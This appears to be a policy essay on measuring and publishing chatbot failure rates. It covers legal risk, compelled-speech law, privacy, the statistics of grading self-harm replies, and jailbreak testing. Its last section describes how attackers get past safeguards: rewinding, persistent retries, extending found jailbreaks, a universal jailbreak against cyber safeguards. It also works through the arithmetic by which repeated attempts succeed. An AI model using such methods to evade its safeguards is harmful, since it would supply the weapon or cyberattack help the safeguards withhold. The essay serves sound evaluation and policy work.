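A company that publishes a 1% failure rate will find it harder to argue in court that a failure was unforeseeable. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July cybersecurity evaluation in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Published figures on how often the agents ignored their limits could have helped the state make that case.

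Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the complaint cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. A company lawyer who read the complaint might reasonably recommend saying less in public.

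But a company that keeps its failure rate secret also takes legal risks. Polinsky and Shavell point to lawsuits over undisclosed dangers in drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. People who sue in the United States can usually demand relevant internal records, so a company that has measured its failure rate may have to hand it over even if it never published it. A company could avoid this by not measuring the rate, unless the law required it to. A low rate could also help a company show that it had taken reasonable care.

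Another response is to protect companies that report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the best-known model, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

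A version of the aviation model for American railways did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical information.

Unlike a public failure rate, the aviation system is also meant to help the industry learn from mistakes, and it encourages people to report by giving up most of the chance to hold them accountable. A failure rate with the company's name removed would not help a parent choose a chatbot. The threat of enforcement can also help. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

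Regulators who want companies to learn from failures and also be held accountable for them may need a separate system for each. Chatbot companies could publish failure rates under their own names and report individual failures and near misses confidentially, with protection from penalties. A law could also prevent a plaintiff from proving negligence with the published rate alone. A bereaved family could still use the conversations themselves, which would probably be its best evidence.

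### Compelled speech

A US law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so a developer could challenge a mandate under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |
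| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive the first test and usually survive the third, so the choice of test often decides the case.

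The main precedent against a mandate concerns AB 587, a California law from 2022. The law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. They also had to count the posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. X, formerly Twitter, sued over the law.

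The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with X in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. Judge Milan Smith's opinion held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies convey their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed it, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways, such as by requiring companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories of content without making them define those categories.

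The ruling covered the counts as well as the definitions, so a disclosure can face strict scrutiny even if it is only a number. But the court distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" without naming controversial topics.

The case ended in a settlement. California conceded that the disputed provisions violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 in costs, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law, which the state told Courthouse News it would enforce. The trial court entered final judgment in March 2025.

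Another Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be closer to chatbot safety. In August 2024, the court blocked a requirement that online services write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. In the court's view, quoted by the think tank AEI, the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". However, those reports concerned lawful material that the services might show to children, while a failure rate would describe what a company's own product generates.

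Two rulings from 2026 are more favourable to disclosure. In March, a federal judge in California, Jesus Bernal, refused to block AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, had challenged the law. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Bernal's opinion treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. He applied intermediate scrutiny, though, and warned that xAI might still win later. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

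In August, John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed X's challenge to a New York law that resembles AB 587. Cronan found the required information purely factual and compared it to calorie counts. Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie food than the salad chain Sweetgreen, he wrote, but the number of calories is still a fact (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law*).

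Like a calorie count, a failure rate describes a product and helps customers compare it with others, but it has no fixed unit, because someone has to decide what counts as an unsafe reply. If the state decides, a company may have to describe its own product as harmful by a standard it rejects. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

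A mandate would therefore be legally safer if it required companies to report facts that involve little judgment, such as the share of sampled conversations about suicide in which the chatbot described a method or never mentioned a crisis service. Requiring companies to count suggestions of substitute behaviours for self-harm as failures would be riskier, since clinicians disagree about them. Requiring a failure rate for extremism or misinformation would be riskier still, because it would come close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. The First Amendment is a good reason to draft a US mandate narrowly, but it doesn't clearly rule one out, and it doesn't bind lawmakers in Europe.

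### Reading intimate conversations

Checking how a chatbot treats suicidal users means examining their conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that SB 243's existing duty to respond to suicidal thoughts may lead companies to monitor users' chats, store information about their mental health and draw sensitive conclusions about them. This could go against users' wishes and conflict with privacy laws. A duty to report failure rates could also require companies to keep the conversations longer so that graders and auditors could check them.

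Reading users' conversations to measure failures could also deter people from asking for help. The Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. Some of them might not have confided in it if they had expected a stranger to read the conversation. To publish a separate rate for teenagers, the company would also have to know which users were teenagers, and it might collect more information from everyone to find out.

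But much of this monitoring already happens. SB 243 requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI has estimated how often they appear in ChatGPT conversations. The additional intrusion would be reviewing a sample, and 1,500 conversations would be a tiny share of those a large company already scans. Reviewers could work inside the company's systems, with names removed, and the company could delete the copies after the audit. However, people in crisis often describe their families, schools and jobs, and these details could still identify them.

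Asking users for permission would protect their privacy better, but it could distort the result, since people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse. Simulated users would avoid the privacy problem but wouldn't give a failure rate for real people. A mandate that uses real conversations would therefore involve some loss of privacy, which is a good reason to keep the sample small and limit it to the most serious harms.

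### Models the developer can't monitor

The developer of an open-weight model can't measure its failure rate in ordinary use, because other people run the model and the conversations never reach the developer. Users can also change the model or remove its safeguards. A law that required every developer to report a rate from real conversations would effectively ban open-weight models. Exempting those models would give developers a way to avoid the duty and leave out products whose safeguards are especially easy to remove.

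Lawmakers could instead require disclosure from whoever offers the chatbot to the public. SB 243 already applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, whether or not they built the model. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can sample conversations just as OpenAI can. It also decides which filters and instructions to add, so its reported failure rate would describe the product people use.

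This would also help with products that combine models from several developers, which Wei and Heim expect to become more common. No single developer could calculate the failure rate of such a product, but its operator could. Operators are likely to hear about problems first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

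The developer of an open-weight model could publish results from a standard set of test prompts, as MLCommons did for eight such models. But these results would describe the model as released, not the many altered versions that people run. When someone uses a model privately on a home computer, no operator exists to report failures, so a mandate could not produce a failure rate for those conversations.

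## Can failures in ordinary use be counted?

When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it has the conversations it needs to calculate a failure rate. To calculate the rate for self-harm, it has to define what counts as an unacceptable reply, find the conversations in which a user is at risk, grade the chatbot's replies, and estimate the rate and its uncertainty. At several of these steps, an ordinary error can be as large as the failure rate.

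### Defining an unacceptable reply

AI companies have no shared definition of a bad reply to someone in crisis, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. A reply that explains how to carry out a suicide is clearly bad, but one that simply ends the conversation is harder to judge. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

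A company also has to decide which users count as at risk. The primer describes a spectrum that runs from self-harm without a wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active planning, and people can move in both directions within one conversation. Some users say outright that they want to die, while others only hint at it, for example by calling themselves a burden. Counting only explicit statements would be easier, but it would miss the conversations that a chatbot is most likely to misread.

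The failure rate also depends on whether one counts replies, conversations or people. If a conversation has 20 replies and one is bad, the failure rate is 5% by replies but 100% by conversations. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue for judging the whole dialogue, because risk often builds up over many messages. They cite a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. An auditor who drew one conversation at random from those months might have found nothing wrong with it.

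Even an accurate failure rate for chatbot replies would miss some harm. Morrin and colleagues point out that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep or withdrawal from others without the chatbot ever writing anything overtly unsafe.

### Finding the conversations

OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of such users and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

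| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only one in eight of the users the detector flags is at risk. The detector rarely makes a mistake about any one person, but so few people are at risk that most of its flags are false alarms. For half the flagged users to be at risk, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the users who are not. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

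Including false alarms in the denominator would make the chatbot look safer than it is. If 14 of the 1,425 at-risk users get bad replies, the failure rate is about 1%, but dividing 14 by all 11,410 flagged users gives only 0.12%. The company can avoid this by having trained reviewers or a second model check the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms.

The 75 missed users are a worse problem, because nobody checks their conversations, so the company never counts the failures in them. The chatbot probably also fails these users more often, since it may miss the same hints the detector missed. If the chatbot fails 1% of the users the detector finds and 20% of those the detector misses, the company will count 14 failures and report a rate of 1%. The true figure is 29 failures among 1,500 people, or about 2%.

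A company could hide all its failures, even by accident, if it identified at-risk users with the same classifier that triggers its crisis message. Everyone the classifier flagged would have received the message, so the company would report no missing messages, however many at-risk users the classifier had overlooked.

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal what the detector misses, but in this example only about one unflagged user in 13,000 is at risk. Reviewers would find more at-risk users by concentrating on those the detector almost flagged.

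A second, independently built detector would also help. Suppose one detector finds 1,200 at-risk users, another finds 1,000, and 800 are on both lists. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at:

1,200 × 1,000 / 800 = 1,500

The two detectors found 1,400 people between them and probably missed about 100. The estimate will be too low if both detectors tend to miss the same people, which is likely with users who only hint at suicide.

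### When clinicians disagree

Once the company has found the right conversations, someone has to grade the replies. The clinicians who did this for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but some agreement happens by chance. If two clinicians each marked a quarter of the replies as undesirable at random, they would agree on 62.5% of all replies. On that assumption, 74% agreement, the middle of the range, is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

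*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 replies from four AI models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Researchers typically treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value, and the values in this study ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

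More raters wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Some of the psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies. Some put the most weight on safety, others on keeping the person engaged or on cultural context. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that might match none of these views.

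Three psychiatrists are a small sample, though, and other studies have found better agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested VERA-MH, a set of criteria for rating how safely a chatbot handles suicide risk. Clinicians who used it to rate simulated conversations generally agreed with one another, and an AI grader's ratings matched theirs. In an audit of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, two psychologists agreed on 97% of the cases they reviewed. They only had to decide whether a conversation showed a risk of suicide or self-harm and, if so, whether the chatbot had provided crisis resources.

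Clinicians therefore seem able to agree on narrow factual questions even when they disagree about what makes a good reply. A company could report separately how often its chatbot described a method of self-harm, encouraged self-harm or failed to point the user to help. For broader judgments, it could publish the failure rate under each reviewer's standard. Readers would learn more from a range of 1% to 3% than from an average of 2%, which would hide the disagreement.

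### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Clinicians can't read every reply, so large evaluations often use an AI model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it correctly passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for both kinds of error with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

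true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity marks 2% of replies as bad. The true rate is:

(0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89 ≈ 1.1%

In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 112 are actually bad, and the grader flags 101 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,888 acceptable replies, so almost half of the 200 reported failures are the grader's mistakes.

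The correction works only if the company knows the grader's specificity very precisely. In the next table, the observed rate is still 2% and the sensitivity is still 90%.

| Grader's specificity | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0% |

When the failure rate is about 1%, an error of half a percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated rate by about half. To measure a specificity of 99% to within half a point, people would have to grade about 1,500 acceptable replies by hand. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-graded cases are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points. That may be adequate for comparing general chatbot quality, but the range is far too wide for measuring a failure rate of 1%.

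The correction can fail when the grader is weaker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The formula can also give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8%, which means it wrongly flags 3.2% of negative cases. If such a classifier flagged only 2% of a chatbot's replies, the formula would give a negative failure rate. The study sets negative results to zero, but for a chatbot a zero would only mean that the grader was too inaccurate to measure the rate.

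Lee and colleagues also treat human grades as the truth and assume that people have already settled their disagreements. The formula can correct an AI grader that disagrees with the clinicians, but only when the clinicians have reached a verdict.

When failures are rare, it is simpler to have people recheck every reply the grader marks as bad. In the example, they would read 200 replies, discard the 99 false alarms and keep the 101 real failures. The company would then only need to estimate how many bad replies the grader had missed. If the grader catches 90% of bad replies, the total number of bad replies is 101 / 0.9, or about 112.

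### How many conversations it takes

Even with perfect detection and grading, a small sample can't show that failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. A company that finds no failures can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For Anthropic's 48 simulated conversations, that limit is about 6%.

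The table shows how quickly the work grows if an expert needs ten minutes to read a conversation and the chatbot has 1,500 conversations about suicide a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Relevant conversations needed, with no failures | Expert reading time | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 20 months |

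All 30,000 conversations have to be about suicide. If 0.15% of conversations are, a random sample would need about 20 million conversations to include that many. ChatGPT has enough users for this, since roughly 1.2 million of them show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that. A smaller company would probably release a new model long before it had collected enough conversations to test the old one.

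If even one of the 30,000 conversations contained a failure, the company would also need a larger sample to make the same claim. Several conversations from the same user would provide less information than the same number from different people.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to count failures in the real use of Ash, the mental-health chatbot mentioned above. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Slingshot trained the model to provide crisis resources, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk.

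The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI judge read each conversation four times to look for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. When it flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had missed, two psychologists checked whether the risk was real and whether Ash had provided crisis resources anyway.

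| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Times out of four the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 | At least 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Real risk, according to psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources provided | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign of risk was the letters "SH" in the user's last message, which the psychologists thought could mean self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't give a hotline number. In the third, it helped calm an urge to self-harm, also without giving a number, and the user later thanked it in a comment. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair.

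The study reports the three failures as 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged, but neither denominator is the number of conversations in which someone was at risk. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, which leaves 536 and a failure rate of 0.56%. Those 536 include 456 conversations that the classifier caught and the psychologists didn't review, and if some of those were false alarms, the rate would be higher. With only three failures among the 536, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%, allowing for chance alone.

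The drop from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved. In December, the psychologists saw only conversations that the judge had flagged at least three times. The researchers had also told the judge not to flag some kinds of self-harm, such as urges that a user was resisting with coping strategies.

Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, so the study's figure is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge. Even checking a large sample of them would have left considerable uncertainty. If psychologists had read 3,000 of them and found no failures, there could still have been about 19 among the 19,200, six times as many as the study found.

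The definition of failure was also narrow. A conversation passed if Ash or its classifier provided crisis resources, even if Ash also gave terrible advice. The third failure suggests that a conversation could help someone and still count as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety by whether a reply contains a hotline can be misleading.

They also tested Ash with four published sets of prompts and concluded that it failed far more often on these tests than in real use. They put its failure rate on the suicide and self-harm tests at 0.4% to 11.27%. But the 11.27% is how often Ash directly answered 30 questions about suicide, some of which deserved a direct answer. Almost seven-eighths of its direct answers were to requests for advice or resources for suicidal thoughts, or for help with a suicidal friend. On the 11 questions that clinicians rated high or very high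 risk, Ash gave one direct answer in 1,100 attempts, or 0.09%.

The 0.4% comes from a different test, in which that share of replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide contained harmful material. The share rose to 10% when the testers added a follow-up message meant to get past the safeguards. The researchers ran all four tests without Ash's classifier. The tests and the audit used different prompts, safeguards and definitions of failure, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much test scores exaggerate the danger in real use.

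Despite these problems, the audit shows that a company much smaller than OpenAI can count one narrowly defined failure in real conversations. The audit's most important gap is the unread conversations, and reading more of them could narrow it.

### A disputed test of voting answers

Outsiders can test a chatbot without access to users' conversations, but the company may object that they tested the wrong product. This happened before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) described a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers took common election questions from Google's search suggestions and asked them of seven AI products.

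In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. Part of the test used the company's developer interface, and Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

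Meta had raised a similar objection two years earlier. According to Fortune (2024), a spokesman called the results of another election test "meaningless" because they did not exactly match what an ordinary user would see.

The objection can be valid, since Claude Fable 5.1's failure rates on harmful requests differed elevenfold between the developer interface and the app. But results from a developer interface still matter to people who use other companies' products built on it. Running the same requests through both on the same day, and publishing both failure rates, would settle most of the argument. Anthropic could do this more easily than an outsider because it knows which safeguards are active in each.

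A developer can also study what people ask in ordinary use, not just test questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% included a request that broke the company's election rules.

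In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.002% is five. A count that small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0006% to 0.005%, before allowing for detection errors. Still, the analysis shows that a large developer can find very rare requests in its traffic. Anthropic counted what users asked for, and the next step would be to grade Claude's replies.

### What developers could report now

A large developer could already publish a useful failure rate for self-harm if it defined failure narrowly and had people confirm each case. For example, it might find 1,425 conversations with at-risk users, and reviewers might confirm that the chatbot gave dangerous information or never pointed the user to help in 14 of them. The failure rate would be 1.0%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.6%.

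That range covers only chance variation in the sample. If the developer estimates that it missed another 75 conversations, it should also report how they could change the result. The overall rate would be 14 in 1,500, or 0.9%, if none of the 75 were failures, and 89 in 1,500, or 5.9%, if all of them were. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, but publishing both would give the developer a reason to improve its detection.

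| Figure | Could a large developer report it now? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent | Yes, OpenAI already has | Depends on the detector |
| Share of detected conversations in which the chatbot described a method or never pointed to help | Yes | Leaves out missed conversations |
| Share of at-risk conversations that the detector misses | Roughly | Detectors may miss the same people |
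| Share of replies that clinicians consider inappropriate | Yes, as a range | Clinicians disagree |
| Proof that fewer than 1 in 10,000 at-risk conversations fail | Only for the largest products | Needs about 30,000 relevant conversations |
| Share of users whom the chatbot harmed | No | Needs information from outside the conversation |

The last figure would require research with users. Morrin and colleagues propose asking people to donate their transcripts and, with their consent, linking these to health records, so that researchers could see who later went to hospital or self-harmed.

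Small developers could report the same counts, but the counts would often prove little. If a chatbot had 100 relevant conversations in a year and no failures, its developer could show only that the failure rate was below about 3%. A regulator could combine several years of results if the developer hadn't changed the chatbot too much over that time.

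## Can one figure describe safeguards under attack?

A developer can estimate how often its chatbot fails suicidal users by finding their conversations and grading the replies. This method is much less reliable for people seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack, because someone who gets past a filter may also have evaded the system that flags conversations for review. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes blocked attacks and false alarms but excludes attacks that went undetected.

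Developers therefore ask people or other AI models to attack their products, then report the attack success rate. This rate depends on the attackers' skill, what they know about the safeguards, the attacker budget (how many attempts or how much time they are allowed), and what the testers count as a success.

### Different attackers, different results

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) reports several tests of the model's safeguards against hacking. They include a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to find flaws, and a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

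| Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partner with 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5, single requests | No successes |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8, an older model, with similar safeguards | Two successes in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No successes in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks |
| AISI's experts | Fable 5 | Harmful answers within a few hours, and some multi-step help after about two more days |

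Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002%. The automated attacker's 5% is 2,500 times higher, largely because the attacker had more chances. It could take up to 400 turns with the model on each task and go back whenever a filter blocked it. People in the bug bounty couldn't rewind a conversation, and they had no access to the developer interface, which would have let them automate their attacks. The automated attacker's rate is also measured per task rather than per attempt, so if it completed a task after a hundred blocked messages, Anthropic counted one success in one task.

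The 5% figure is more useful when compared with other results. The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, and 73% on Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so a failed attack probably meant that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. But most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said at launch that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

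An attacker's knowledge matters as well as their persistence. Thirty publicly available techniques all failed, while AISI's experts got answers to harmful questions within hours. A figure of 0% may be a fair estimate for an attacker who copies old techniques from the internet, but it would badly mislead someone worried about a skilled criminal group.

### What counts as success

Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. There was a similar dispute over the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June, because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

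Both disputes are partly about definitions. Fable 5's filter deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor.

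Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts. They get past the filter in 200, the model gives harmful help in 20, and in one the help goes beyond what free tools already offer. The attack success rate is 2%, 0.2% or 0.01%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as a success, and a developer would naturally prefer the lowest figure while a critic would prefer the highest.

A company and an outside tester can also disagree about what safeguards should block. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. In results published by OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in OpenAI's own test, Astra refused over 97% of biology jailbreaks without its production safeguards. The lower score with safeguards on more likely means that SecureBio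 wanted the system to refuse some requests that OpenAI allows, since adding safeguards probably didn't make the model easier to misuse. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the replies it counted as failures varied considerably in how risky they were.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

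1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. Making 1,000 attempts would take only about ten hours, based on Anthropic's estimate that the 100,000 attempts in its public bug bounty took on the order of 1,000 hours.

The same arithmetic makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. If none of the private bounty's 2,000 submissions succeeded, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

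Real attempts aren't independent, though. A safeguard may always fail on some requests and never on others, so repeating a refused request doesn't help. In the invented example below, every attempt on chatbot A has an independent 0.1% chance of success, while chatbot B always answers the same 5% of harmful requests and refuses the rest.

| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed on A | Requests that succeed on B |
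|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |

After one attempt, A's attack success rate is one-fiftieth of B's. The rates are equal after about 51 attempts, and after 1,000, A's is much higher. A developer that published only the single-attempt result would mislead anyone worried about a persistent attacker, even if that result were perfectly accurate.

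Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to work. AISI's experts spent their two extra days on Fable 5 extending a jailbreak they had already found. Developers can counter this by banning accounts after repeated attempts or giving suspicious users a stricter version of the model. A test that lets the attacker continue undisturbed doesn't measure these protections.

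Finally, an attacker may need more than one harmful answer. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single biology reply getting past one layer, because someone making a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. Suppose a project needs ten such answers, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. An attacker with one try at each answer has only a 0.1% chance of getting all ten. With five tries at each, the chance rises to 73%. Detecting and banning the attacker early would therefore help a great deal, even if the filter didn't improve.

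### When one method works everywhere

A universal jailbreak can quickly make an attack success rate out of date. AISI's experts found one for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests that involved several steps and tool use. Digital Today reports that the testing took about six hours.

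For anyone with that method, the attack success rate on those requests was 100%, no matter how many thousands of other attacks the safeguards would have stopped. The average over all known attacks could still have stayed low, because adding one method hardly changes an average over a large number of them. But attackers don't choose methods at random, and they will use the one that works if they can get it.

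The rate can fall just as quickly after a repair. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, so the old success rate for that technique is also out of date. But if 1% of attempts still succeeded, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says the information in the remaining cases wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker.

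Anyone who publishes a failure rate therefore needs to give a date, identify the version of the safeguards, and state whether the testers included the strongest attack they knew.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test on GPT-6 Astra. The first used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts and told them to get past GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from one attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. This "held-out" attacker helps to show whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only those of familiar attackers.

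Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other results are in the system card.

| Fixed jailbreak test | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
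| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

On the cyber test, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. Given OpenAI's margins of error, Astra's refusal rate could be from 88.4% to 94.4%, still far above Sol's.

The improvement on biology looks even larger, but Sol's score of 5.8% is low partly because the attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier models.

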